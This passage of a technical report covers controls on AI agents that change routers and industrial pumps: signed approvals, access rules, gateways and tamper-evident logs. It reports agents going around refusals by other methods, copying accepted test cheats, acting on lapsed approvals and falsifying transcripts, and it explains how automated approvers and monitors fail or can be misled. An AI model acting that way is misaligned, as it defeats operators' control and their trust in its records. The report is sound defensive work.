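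People may also oversee agents differently as they gain experience. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users use automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. Interruption suits a coding task that lasts for hours, but it would have come too late at PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds.

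Operators can try to keep reviewers alert. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests rotating people between tasks, adding deliberate friction, and tracking whether reviewers still ask for more information when the stakes rise. An operator could also copy the design of Anthropic's study and occasionally insert a fake harmful request to measure how carefully its own engineers read.

### Approving a bounded plan once

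Another way to reduce the number of prompts is to approve a plan in advance. NIST mentions work on approved "flight plans" for agents. For the packet loss, Ben might approve this plan:

- Read the counters on routers 5 to 9.
- If link A shows more than 1,000 damaged packets a minute and link B shows none, raise the cost of link A to 1,000.
- If the loss continues for five minutes, restore the old cost.
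- Make no other change, and stop at 02:45.

Ben makes one decision instead of a dozen, and he can see what each step is for. The gateway then checks every command against the plan. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that approval of a defined batch can still be checked afterwards if the authorisation server records what the batch covered. A plan that ended with "and take any other steps needed" would lose this advantage, because the gateway could not determine which commands the plan allowed.

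People seem to examine plans more closely than individual permission requests. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. Users probably reject some plans because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% does not measure how many harmful plans they catch.

Some systems also let the reviewer edit a request before approving it, as *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes. Ben might shorten the plan's time limit, for example. The gateway must then treat his edited version as the approved one and discard the agent's original.

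It should also be clear what a refusal covers. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent then continued by another method. The interviewee could not tell whether the agent still respected the boundary. If Ben refuses to raise the cost of link A because he wants no rerouting tonight, the agent might lower the cost of link B, which has the same effect. The refusal should therefore cover the outcome. One way to do this is to block every tool that can reroute traffic until a person lifts the block.

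### Approval by other agents

ASD's ACSC recommends that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Other agents do not get tired and can answer within seconds at any hour, but they may all make the same mistake.

Suppose each approving agent misses a harmful command with probability *m*. If *k* agents make their errors independently, the chance that all of them miss it is

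*m*<sup>*k*</sup>

Anthropic's automatic check had a miss rate of 11% in the tester study. At that rate (*m* = 11%), three agents with independent errors would together miss about 0.13% of harmful commands. If they always made the same errors, they would miss 11%, as one agent would.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) reports a test in which 15 current models from nine vendors all made the same error. They all approved an action when they saw the agent's own description, which left out a harmful detail, so using 15 approvers gave no more protection than using one. All 15 refused when they saw the actual call. Across a wider set of attacks, showing the models the actual call raised the share they caught from 30% to 98%. It also led them to refuse 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material.

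Anthropic designed its automatic approver, a second model, to see the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision. In tests that Anthropic reported in March, the approver wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approver detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented to it. An approver for the router agent might similarly read Ana's "stop the packet loss" as permission to restart a router.

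Anthropic's approver also does not see what the agent's tools returned, which keeps most hostile text away from it but can hide evidence it needs. If Ana asks the agent to stop the packet loss and the agent proposes raising the cost of link B, the approver cannot know that link A is the faulty one. If it could read the tickets, the customer's false report might mislead it too. A better approver for this job would get the counters directly from the routers and ignore both the tickets and the agent's account of them. Giving the approver different evidence from the agent probably does more to make their errors independent than using a different model.

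Approving agents might also influence one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied coding agents that shared a record of their work. Each problem included a faulty test that an agent could pass only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

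These experiments are only indirectly relevant to command approval, because almost all of them measured whether agents copied a cheat, not whether they would approve one. In the one experiment with an AI reviewer, the reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats also cheated, although the record marked nearly all of the cheats as rejected. So a reliable reviewer may block a bad command without stopping other agents from trying something similar. An operator could reduce the risk of bad approvals by having approvers vote before they see one another's answers, and the risk of copying by keeping rejected commands out of the text that other agents read.

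Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, even though its testers caught so few dangerous commands. That advice makes sense if such reviews are rare and the reviewer has time to think. It also fits the agencies' combination of agents and a person, because the agents can reject obvious mistakes and leave the person fewer decisions. This would help less if Ben began to assume that anything the agents approved was safe.

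### How an approved command can change

Suppose Ben reads the proposed change to link A carefully and approves it at 02:16. Several things can still go wrong before the router receives the command:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| The parameters | A faulty program replaces "link A" with "link B" |
| The number of times it runs | An engineer repairs link A and restores its cost, and then a second copy of the command raises it again |
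| The network | Maintenance begins on link B, which can no longer carry the traffic |
| The tool | Someone edits the tool so that it changes every link on the router |
| The approval | Ben withdraws it at 02:17, but the agent has already read it |

Such faults have occurred in widely used products. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories for faults, all since fixed, in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after something it depended on had changed. In one Cursor case, a user approved a tool server's entry in a settings file, and the approval still applied after someone edited the command in that entry. In a Claude Code case, the user approved one exact version of a plugin, but the product ran another version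 with the same name.

The tools that developers use to build agents often have the same weakness. Kodathala and colleagues could measure whether eight approval mechanisms kept a call fixed after approval. Three did, one did partly, and four let another component change the call before it ran. In five mechanisms, an action approved once could run twice if the system restored an earlier saved state. They also checked seven mechanisms for a limit on how many approval requests an agent could make in one run, and none had one.

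Telling the agent that an approval has lapsed helps, but not reliably. Santos-Grueiro instructed agents to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held, then altered the approval or a condition partway through the task. Without notice, GPT-5.6 Sol still made the change in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. An explicit notice cut these figures to one and zero. When the agents could instead look up the current status, GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always did so and made two unauthorised changes, but Sonnet often did not and made 22. The service that makes the change therefore has to check the approval itself.

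### Signing the exact command

Ben can fix this by signing a precise description of the command with a key that the agent cannot reach. ASD's ACSC recommends cryptographic signing for authorised commands. Banks in Europe already follow a similar principle. Kodathala and colleagues explain that European payment rules tie the customer's approval code to the amount and the payee, so changing either makes the code invalid.

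The agent first sends its proposed command to the gateway. The gateway converts it to a standard form, with fixed field names, order and number formats, so that one command always produces the same hash. It stores that version and adds the conditions for running it. The signed message, *m*, might contain:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Command | Set link cost to 1,000 |
| Target | Router 7, link A |
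| Expected state | Configuration version 482; link A's cost is 10; link B is not under maintenance |
| Tool | Hash of the approved link-cost tool |
| Expiry | 02:21 |
| One-time number | A random value that the gateway has never used before |

The gateway displays these details on Ben's phone. It writes the display itself from the stored command and puts the agent's explanation in a separate box marked as untrusted. If Ben agrees, his phone computes

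*s* = Sign(Ben's private key, H(*m*))

and returns *s* to the gateway. A "yes" typed into the agent's own chat window would be much weaker evidence, because the agent controls both the question and the record of the answer. Zhao quotes an IETF draft on agent identity, according to which such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization".

Before it sends anything to the router, the gateway makes seven checks:

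1. Ben's public key verifies *s* against the hash of the stored message.
2. Ben may approve this kind of change, is not the person who requested it, and has not withdrawn his approval.
3. The time is before 02:21.
4. Nobody has used the one-time number before.
5. Router 7 and link B are still in the expected state.
6. The tool's current hash matches the one in the message.
7. The operator's policy still allows the command.

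If all seven checks pass, the gateway runs its stored copy and ignores any new version the agent sends. Changing "A" to "B" makes the first check fail, and trying to run the command a second time makes the fourth fail. Unlike a DPoP proof, this signature covers the link and its new cost.

The gateway has to record the one-time number as used before it sends the command. If it sent the command first and crashed before recording the number, it might send the command again after restarting. If it records the number first, a crash may leave an approved command unsent, and Ben then has to approve it again. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a gate that uses up a single-use permission before it runs the action.

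One signature should cover all the fields. Suppose Ben approves a change for configuration version 482. The configuration then moves to version 483, and Carla, another engineer, approves the change for that version but later withdraws her approval. A gateway that checks each fact separately might find that Ben's approval is still live and that Carla's names the current version. It would then run the command, although no live approval covers version 483. Santos-Grueiro proves that separate checks permit this error and that requiring all the facts to belong to the same approval prevents it, as long as the services that supply the facts are honest.

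The expected state should contain only the facts the decision depends on. If it included the exact error count on link A, the approval would become invalid within a second. If it left out the maintenance on link B, the gateway could overload that link even though the signature was valid.

Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway that shows, signs and runs the stored command in this way. In scripted tests it stopped every attempt to replace or repeat an approved action, while a design that tied approval only to a session allowed them all. A simulated reviewer who compared the display with the task missed 3% of misleading requests, down from 54% when the agent wrote the display. The gateway helped much less when the agent sent many requests, and a simulated reviewer who could tire still approved a harmful one 45% to 60% of the time. These reviewer figures come from the researchers' models,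 as no real people took part. Using a phone gave no measurable advantage over a trustworthy display on the agent's own machine, although that result assumes that the agent cannot tamper with the display.

### The moment between the check and the change

The network can also change after the gateway finishes its checks. For facts that the router stores, the gateway can combine the check and the change in one step by asking the router to apply the new cost only if its configuration is still version 482. Not all routers support this.

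The maintenance calendar and the record of approvals are in other systems, which the router cannot check. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a short reservation. The approval service confirms that the approval is valid and issues a single-use permission that names the exact change, the expected version and an expiry time. If the permission lasts *τ* seconds and each system's clock is within *ε* seconds of the true time, the change can happen at most

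*τ* + 2*ε*

seconds after the approval service last checked. With a five-second permission and clocks accurate to a tenth of a second, Ben's withdrawal could go unnoticed for up to 5.2 seconds. A shorter permission narrows the gap but fails more often on a slow network, which is a real concern when the agent is there to repair one. The extra checks themselves take little time. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, they added less than a millisecond on average.

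### Signed task definitions and tool versions

Someone who can rewrite the agent's task or its tools does not need to tamper with a command. ASD's ACSC therefore recommends cryptographic integrity checks for task definitions and their constraints. For the router agent, the definition might be "find the cause of packet loss between the two sites; change only link costs; leave the firewalls alone". An engineer signs it, and the agent's runtime verifies the signature before starting. A signature cannot make the model obey the definition, so the gateway should also keep its own signed copy and enforce the constraints in it.

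Tools need the same protection. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) lists tool integrity as one of the conditions for an agent's actions to match its user's intent. Its example of a violation is an image-generation tool with hidden code that steals the user's login key. The agencies advise operators to keep a list of permitted tools and versions and to verify them regularly. An entry for the link-cost tool would contain the hash of its code, its parameters and the description the model reads. The description matters because changing it from "raises the cost of one link" to "use this first for any network fault" could alter the agent's choices without any change to the code.

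The list has to identify each version by its hash because a name or version label can later point to different code, as it did in the Claude Code case. If the main program downloads other packages when it runs, the entry must also cover those packages or forbid the downloads. If another company runs the tool on its own server, the operator can compare the tool's description with the approved one but cannot see whether the code has changed. The operator then has to trust that company, obtain attestation from its server or run the tool itself.

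Pinning versions also delays security fixes. When a supplier corrects a flaw, the operator has to review the new version and sign a new entry before the agent can use it. A hurried reviewer may sign a harmful update, and the signature would then prove only that the agent is running the version the reviewer accepted.

### What a signature leaves unproved

All these guarantees depend on cryptography. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) reported new weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet, though they say these pose no immediate threat to the public.

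A valid signature does not prove that a command was wise, even if the cryptography is flawless. If the customer's false ticket misleads both the agent and Ben, Ben's signed order to raise the cost of link B will still pass all seven checks. The records would show that his key approved exactly this change but, as Zhao notes, not what he understood when he approved it. The gateway can improve his chances of noticing the error by reading current error counts for both links from the routers itself and displaying them beside the command.

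## Applying these controls to network devices and industrial equipment

In the examples so far, the gateway has checked each command and the router has run whatever the gateway passed on. Anyone who can log in to the router without going through the gateway avoids those checks, so the router needs its own rules. Modern routers can enforce quite detailed rules, but much industrial equipment cannot even identify who sent a command.

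### Checking each command with TACACS+

TACACS+ is a protocol that lets routers and switches refer login and permission decisions to a central server. It dates from the 1990s, and the IETF published a full description in 2020 as RFC 8907. Suppose the network-operations agent logs in to router 7 and enters a command that changes a link's cost:

1. The router sends the server the account name, "netops-agent", along with the command and its arguments.
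2. The server applies the operator's rules. It can allow the command, allow it with different arguments, refuse it or report an error.
3. The router runs or rejects the command accordingly. It also sends the server a record of every command entered, if the operator has switched this on.

A simpler method checks permission once per session. The server gives the account a privilege level from 0 to 15 at login, and each level includes the commands of all lower levels. This suits an agent badly because, if changing a link's routing metric requires level 15, the agent also gets every other command on the router. The operator can move that command to a lower level, but then every account at that level can use it.

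A server that checks each command can still lack the context needed to judge it. On many routers, an engineer types one line to select a link and another to set its cost. The router sends a separate request for each line, so the server may receive "cost 1000" with nothing to show which link it applies to. The request also has a field for the account name but no standard field identifying the person an agent is working for. The operator would need the gateway's records to connect the command to Ana.

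The original TACACS+ protocol protects its messages poorly. An attacker on the path between router and server can read and alter them, which could turn a refusal into an approval, so the IETF calls the protocol's method "obfuscation". *Terminal Access Controller Access-Control System Plus (TACACS+) over TLS 1.3* (Dahm, Heasley and colleagues, 2025) replaces this method with mutual TLS. Servers that use the new version must refuse unprotected connections. Operators with older routers will have to run separate servers for them, so the weak version will probably remain in use for years.

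### Limiting the agent to one setting

NETCONF is a protocol through which programs read and change a router's configuration as structured data instead of typed commands. Each setting has a path, like a file inside nested folders, so a rule can refer to a single link. Bierman and Bjorklund (2018), in *Network Configuration Access Control Model*, define a standard format for such rules, known as NACM. If the operator puts "netops-agent" in a group called "network-agents", these rules let it read everything and change only the cost of link A:

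```xml
<rule-list>
  <name>agent-rules</name>
  <group>network-agents</group>
  <rule>
    <name>read-all</name>
    <module-name>*</module-name>
    <access-operations>read</access-operations>
    <action>permit</action>
  </rule>
  <rule>
    <name>change-link-a-cost</name>
    <path xmlns:ex="http://example.com/routing">
      /ex:links/ex:link[ex:name='A']/ex:cost
    </path>
    <access-operations>update</access-operations>
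    <action>permit</action>
  </rule>
  <rule>
    <name>deny-other-changes</name>
    <module-name>*</module-name>
    <access-operations>create update delete</access-operations>
    <action>deny</action>
  </rule>
</rule-list>
```

The router applies the first rule that matches a request. A request to change link A's cost doesn't match "read-all", which covers only reading, but matches "change-link-a-cost" and succeeds. A request to change link B, or to delete link A, reaches "deny-other-changes" and fails.

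The designers of a configuration format can mark sensitive settings, such as keys, so that routers hide them by default. An explicit rule like "read-all" overrides that mark and exposes them. The operator should therefore place rules that deny access to those settings above the read-all rule.

NACM also cannot limit the new cost to 1,000 or require an open incident, so the gateway still has to check both. NACM can help limit when the agent writes, because a central server can tell the router which groups an account belongs to when a session starts. The operator could then give the agent write permission only for an approved session. In Microsoft's deployment, where agents are not allowed to write to devices, the rule for link A would apply to a playbook's account.

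Commercial router software supports these rules, and IP Infusion's *NetConf Access Control Model User Guide* documents one supplier's version. The rules apply only to NETCONF and RESTCONF, a similar protocol that works over the web. If the agent can also use the router's command line, the operator needs TACACS+ or another control there.

### Changes that undo themselves

A permitted change can still cut the operator off from the router. NETCONF has an optional feature for this, the *confirmed commit*, in which the router restores its old configuration unless it receives a confirmation in time. Suppose the operator manages router 7 over link A, and someone has left a filter on link B that blocks management traffic:

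| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:16:00 | The gateway locks the configuration and enters the new cost for link A in a draft copy |
| 02:16:05 | The gateway sends a confirmed commit with a limit of 120 seconds, and the router applies the draft |
| 02:16:10 | Traffic moves to link B, where the filter cuts the gateway's connection to the router |
| 02:18:05 | The router has received no confirmation, so it restores the old cost and the gateway can connect again |

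With an ordinary change, the gateway could not send the command to undo it. Here the operator loses access for about two minutes. The default limit in the NETCONF standard is 10 minutes, which allows more time for tests but increases the maximum outage. The router may restore the old cost sooner if it detects that the gateway's connection has ended.

After the change, the gateway opens a new connection to the router and tests the network. If the change has worked, the gateway sends a second commit to make it permanent. The protection this feature gives depends on that test. If the agent's software confirms every change immediately, the timer never runs out. A test that only checks whether the router is reachable would also miss many mistakes. For example, if the agent raised the routing cost of link B instead of link A, the gateway could probably still reach router 7 over the faulty link.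 The gateway should therefore confirm a change only if its own readings show that packet loss has fallen.

The lock matters because without it, restoring the router's whole configuration could erase a change that another engineer made during those two minutes. But a lock also stops everyone else from making changes. Bierman and Bjorklund warn that an attacker could use one to block administrators, and that the router cannot distinguish this from normal use. The operator can let the gateway lock the configuration but deny the agent that permission.

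### Why industrial equipment is harder

Operational technology (OT) means computers that monitor or control physical equipment. Suppose a water company uses a similar agent to investigate low pressure, and the agent proposes raising the speed of pump 3 from 1,200 to 1,500 revolutions per minute (rpm).

The pump's controller uses Modbus, a protocol from 1979 that is still common in industry. A Modbus command contains the device number, a code for the operation, the location of the setting and the new value. It has no field for the sender's identity and no signature. The controller runs any correctly formed command that reaches it, so it cannot apply a rule such as "the agent may only read".

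*Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), from CISA and four other US government departments and agencies, describes industrial equipment that stays in service for decades and often runs continuously, leaving few opportunities for updates. Some older devices may go offline when an ordinary scanning tool probes them. An agent with read-only access could therefore stop a pump by probing the network too actively. A company can avoid this by giving the agent a copy of the readings instead of a connection to the devices.

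Timing requirements are also stricter. Protective devices in electrical substations exchange emergency messages that must arrive within a few milliseconds. Malik and colleagues report that 99% of authorisation checks in Microsoft's deployment finished within 8.1 milliseconds. That delay would be negligible for an agent, but it could be too long for a message that disconnects a damaged power line.

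The most serious difference is that some harm to industrial equipment is permanent. A network usually recovers when a router restores an old link cost, but restoring pump 3's old speed does not repair a burst pipe.

### Secure versions of industrial protocols

Some industrial protocols now have versions that authenticate commands. Many electricity and water utilities use DNP3, whose Secure Authentication extension works as follows:

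1. The control station sends a command *c*, such as "set pump 3 to 1,250 rpm".
2. The device replies with a fresh random number *n*.
3. The station computes *t* = MAC(*K*, *n* ‖ *c*), where *K* is a secret key that it shares with the device, and sends *t*.
4. The device computes the same value and runs the command only if the two match.

As with a signed challenge, an attacker cannot forge *t* without the key or reuse an old *t*. The extension does not encrypt the command, so an eavesdropper can still read it.

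The IEC 62351 standards provide similar security for power grids. They add TLS to several protocols, define user roles and cover key management. They also protect the fast messages inside substations. They first specified public-key signatures for those messages, but small processors took too long to compute the signatures, so later editions allow message authentication codes.

According to CISA, most operational technology (OT) networks operate without authentication or encryption. Even where equipment supports a secure version of its communication protocol, operators often leave it disabled to simplify integration or stay compatible with older devices. CISA describes all industries together, so adoption may be higher in power grids than in factories.

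CISA generally recommends signing messages rather than encrypting them, partly because an expired certificate does not stop operations if the messages remain readable. This works only if the equipment accepts commands whose signatures it cannot verify, in which case an attacker could send such commands too.

Like a signature, *t* does not show that a command is safe. If the agent works through the control station, the station will compute a valid *t* for any command the agent requests.

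### A gateway for equipment that cannot check callers

The water company can instead put a gateway in front of the old controllers. IEC 62443, a family of security standards for industrial systems, divides a site into *zones*, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs. Controlled connections called *conduits* join the zones. For pump 3, the company might use four zones:

| Zone | Contents | Connections |
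|---|---|---|
| Business | The agent and a copy of the sensor readings | May send requests to the gateway |
| Buffer | The gateway | May change the speed of pump 3 |
| Control | Pump controllers and operators' screens | Sends readings out over a one-way link |
| Safety | A separate pressure sensor and shut-off switch | Accepts nothing from the agent or the gateway |

A one-way link, or *data diode*, has a transmitter on one side and only a receiver on the other. Nobody can send a command back through it, even by exploiting a software flaw. This link is enough if the company wants only advice from the agent, since a person can enter any change in the control room. An agent that makes changes itself needs another conduit leading into the control zone, which also gives attackers a possible way in.

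When the agent requests a new speed, the gateway makes the same checks on identity and authority as the router gateway does. It also compares the requested speed *v* with fixed limits and with the speed one minute earlier, *v*<sub>0</sub>:

1,000 ≤ *v* ≤ 1,500 and |*v* − *v*<sub>0</sub>| ≤ 50

Under these limits, the agent has to raise the speed to 1,500 rpm in steps over about six minutes, which gives an operator time to see the pressure rising. The gateway sends each accepted step to the controller as a Modbus command.

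Limits on individual values miss some dangerous combinations. A speed of 1,500 rpm may be safe when the outlet valve is open and dangerous when it is closed. The gateway therefore needs to read the valve's position and the pressure before each step, preferably from sensors that the agent cannot influence.

The controller will still run commands from anyone who gets past the gateway, such as a contractor who plugs a laptop into the control network. CISA cautions that people can bridge supposedly isolated networks and that administrators can misconfigure the boundaries between them. An encrypted tunnel between the zones protects commands in transit but does not check whether they are safe.

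CISA also advises against connecting the identity systems of the business and control networks directly, since an intruder who steals business passwords could then use them to reach the equipment. The gateway should therefore accept the agent's certificate on the business network and use a separate account on the control network. Only the gateway's account will appear on the control network, so the company needs the gateway's records to find out which agent and which engineer were responsible for an action.

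The safety zone limits the damage if all of this fails. Its sensor and switch cut the pump's power when pressure passes a fixed limit, whatever the controller or the agent has ordered. The zone has to be actually separate, because attackers have targeted safety systems. The Trisis malware, which investigators found at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, could reprogram the plant's safety controllers. Even when the safety system works, customers will lose their water supply if the agent repeatedly pushes the pressure past the limit, because the system protects the pipes by stopping the pump.

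### What the authorities recommend

Nine agencies from seven countries addressed these risks in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). They write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because such models can invent plausible but false information. For systems that include AI, their advice includes the following:

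- A person should be involved when AI actively controls equipment.
- Data should flow out of the control network to the AI system, without giving the system lasting access in the other direction.
- Logs should record the AI system under an identity distinct from those of people and ordinary machines.
- Equipment should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control if the AI system fails or performs badly.

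The guidance is voluntary and does not ban active control by AI. It advises caution because a problem can grow before operators notice it. It describes typical uses that are less risky than the pump example. Sensors, controllers and site-wide monitoring mostly use predictive models trained on measurements. Language models typically run in business systems, possibly with data exported from the control network.

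Human involvement has limits here, as it does with routers. Operators who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to run the equipment manually. CISA and its partners therefore recommend training operators to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or what they can see and hear. An operator who compares the agent's pressure reading with a separate gauge is more likely to notice an error than one who only reads the agent's explanation.

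Suppliers may also add AI that the operator did not plan for. Some industrial devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work. The guidance advises operators to ask suppliers where the models run, whether the device can work without continuous internet access, and whether the operator can switch off the AI features.

South argues, more ambitiously, that authorisation should become part of the *safety case*, the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for its intended use. For an agent that manages a city's water, the delegated authority would include physical limits that software can enforce, such as a range for reservoir levels and a maximum pressure. Any high-consequence decision outside those limits would go to a human operator.

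This is compatible with the agencies' advice if engineers set the limits and conventional software enforces them, because the model then makes no safety decision. In OT, CISA wants changes to access policies to go through the same formal process as changes to equipment, including reviews by engineers and safety specialists, so policy changes would be much slower than they are at Microsoft.

A safety case that depends on the gateway would also need evidence that the gateway is extremely reliable. Such evidence is hard to maintain for complex software that needs frequent security updates. The water company would do better to base its safety case mainly on the simple, separate pressure switch and use the gateway to make it less likely that the switch is needed.

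### Keeping people in control when a service fails

Strict access control can cause harm by locking out the people who need to act. If packet loss cuts a router off from its TACACS+ server, the router may refuse commands from the engineers trying to repair it. To reduce this risk, the operator can place servers at several sites. Dahm and colleagues also require support for storing the full certificate chain on the router, so that a router at an isolated site can verify the server without contacting the authority that issued its certificate.

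Many routers can also fall back on an account stored on the device when they can't reach the authentication server. An attacker could exploit this by blocking the connection to the server and then logging in with a stolen local password. The operator can prevent remote attackers from doing this by setting the router to accept the local account only over a cable plugged into it.

A faulty rule can lock everyone out too. NACM therefore allows a *recovery session*, which is exempt from every rule. YumaWorks' *Access Control*, the documentation for its NETCONF software, recommends having at least one account that can open such a session to repair broken rules, but not using it in normal operation. The standard lets each supplier decide how a router recognises a recovery session. If a password is enough to open one, an agent that finds the password in an old file can change anything through NETCONF.

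In OT, CISA calls emergency access "non-negotiable", because a login problem must not stop an operator from preventing an accident. It suggests *break-glass accounts*, which are short-lived, strictly audited and used only in emergencies. Getting access also has to be quick, or staff may create unofficial ways around the controls. At Microsoft, people can use break-glass access to connect directly to network devices, but agents and automated workflows cannot.

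The water company could keep the credential for its break-glass account on a hardware key, locked in a control room cabinet, where no agent can read it. Using the key would set off an alarm, and the company would replace the credential afterwards. The gateway should also suspend the agent's permission to make changes while the account is in use. Otherwise, the agent might treat an engineer's emergency change as a fault and reverse it.

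The equipment also has to keep working if the agent or the gateway fails. CISA recommends designing each zone to run its essential functions without outside networks, so the pump's controller should be able to maintain pressure on its own. But if the connection fails just after the agent raises the speed to 1,500 rpm, the pump may stay at that speed when demand falls overnight. The company could program the controller to return to a default speed unless it receives a renewed command every few minutes, much as a router reverses an unconfirmed change. Engineers would have to choose that default for each process, because slowing a pump could be dangerous if firefighters are drawing water.

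## Keeping logs that the agent cannot alter

Investigators often depend on the gateway's records to find out which agent and which engineer were responsible for a change to a router or a pump. The records need enough detail to identify both, and the operator needs to know if anyone has altered them.

### What to record

For the change to link A, a useful entry would have six parts:

| Field | Example |
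|---|---|
| Agent | netops-agent, with the certificate number of this copy |
| Delegating person | Ana |
| Request | Raise the cost of link A on router 7 to 1,000 |
| Decision | Allowed at 02:16 under policy version 31, with Ben's signed approval |
| Exact command | The full text that the gateway sent to the router |
| Result | Router 7 confirmed configuration version 483; packet loss fell to zero |

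The request and the command need separate fields because a fault or an attacker can make them differ. Both fields must include the values involved. Zhao points out that an IETF draft on agent identity sets seven minimum fields for audit records but does not require details such as an email's recipient. A log that met this minimum could show that the agent changed a link's cost without showing which link.

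*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) also records hashes of the documents the agent consulted, so investigators could, for example, trace a wrong change back to a customer's false ticket. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because logging it raises privacy concerns and some model providers may forbid it. ASD's ACSC, by contrast, advises operators to monitor agents' internal reasoning. An operator could store the reasoning separately for a short time and use it to find leads, but not as proof.

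### Why the agent's own account is not enough

The runtime, the software around the model, usually writes the record of what an agent did. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the runtime. Three kept append-only logs, but the runtime wrote them.

Logs kept by an agent's runtime can have gaps even when nobody tampers with them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent several, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. It dropped replies in 19 of the 28 runs in one set, either for this reason or for one other. The saved records looked complete, and Dai and colleagues found the gaps only because they kept a second log outside the runtime.

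Agents can tamper with their own records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from the Hugging Face incident were falsified in places, all on a small scale.

Careful reading is a poor way to catch this. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records and asked readers, who saw one record at a time, whether anyone had altered it:

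| Reader | Altered records identified | Genuine records wrongly called altered |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

The researchers used only changes that another model could not reliably spot even when comparing the altered copy with the original, so these rates apply to skilful tampering. Readers would probably notice clumsier changes more often.

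### Moving the log out of the agent's reach

ASD's ACSC recommends isolating agents in environments where they cannot write to logs. A rule inside the agent's own software is too weak to protect the logs. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they studied controlled file access at the same privilege level at which they processed input, so an attacker who took over the input processing could probably bypass the file rules too.

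For the router agent, the gateway can write the log entries and send them to a server on another machine, using an account the agent cannot access. The agent may add notes, which the server labels as the agent's own. The gateway should write one entry before it sends a command and another when the result arrives. If it wrote only the second, a crash in between could leave an unrecorded change on the router.

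The log server can also use append-only storage, which accepts new entries but prevents anyone from editing or deleting old ones until a fixed period ends. This protects the log from someone who steals an ordinary account on the server, but only if the storage system works as designed. Crosby and Wallach noted this weakness in the "write only" appliances then on sale in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). An intruder with an administrator's password may be able to replace the whole log. Cryptography cannot prevent that, but it can make it detectable.

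### A hash chain with one altered entry

In a *hash chain*, the server stores a hash with each entry that covers both the entry and the previous hash. If *e*<sub>i</sub> is entry number *i*, its hash is

*h*<sub>i</sub> = H(*h*<sub>i−1</sub> ‖ *e*<sub>i</sub>)

The first entry uses an agreed starting value in place of a previous hash. Suppose the log has three entries, and an intruder later changes "link A" to "link B" in the second. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters:

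| Entry | Original text | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:14 netops-agent, for Ana, reads router 7's counters | 3f9a | 3f9a |
| 2 | 02:16 gateway sends "set link A cost to 1,000" | b27c | 91e0 |
| 3 | 02:17 router 7 confirms the change | 5d08 | c4f6 |

An auditor who recomputes the chain finds that the second hash no longer matches. If the intruder replaces b27c with 91e0, the second entry passes, but the third fails because its hash depended on b27c. The intruder can replace the third hash too, and the whole chain then looks valid. Only someone who kept a copy of the original third hash, 5d08, elsewhere can tell that the log has changed.

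Operators therefore have to copy the final hash off the log server regularly. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for authorising agents' tool calls, makes this hash available for them to store in a separate append-only system. The design also numbers the entries, which lets its checking software tell a missing entry from an altered one.

The newest entry is the most vulnerable to tampering because no later hash covers it. When Bindschaedler and colleagues edited or deleted entries at ten positions in a 10,000-entry log, a hash chain without outside copies revealed the tampering at all but the last entry.

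### Replacing and erasing keys

An intruder can rebuild a hash chain because computing a hash requires no secret. The log server could instead use a MAC, the keyed hash behind macaroons, but an intruder who controls the server can find the key there. Bellare and Yee (2001; first version 1998) therefore have the server regularly replace its key and erase the old one. This gives the log *forward integrity*, which means that an intruder cannot forge entries from before the break-in.

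Suppose the server starts at 02:00 with a random key *k*<sub>0</sub>, and an auditor keeps a copy offline. Every minute, the server computes

*k*<sub>j+1</sub> = H(*k*<sub>j</sub>)

and erases *k*<sub>j</sub>. It protects each entry with a MAC under the current key, so the entry about link A at 02:16 uses *k*<sub>16</sub>. An intruder who takes over the server at 02:20 finds *k*<sub>20</sub> and can compute every later key. To alter the 02:16 entry without detection, the intruder would need *k*<sub>16</sub>, and finding it would mean running the hash function backwards. The auditor can compute *k*<sub>16</sub> from *k*<sub>0</sub> and check the entry.

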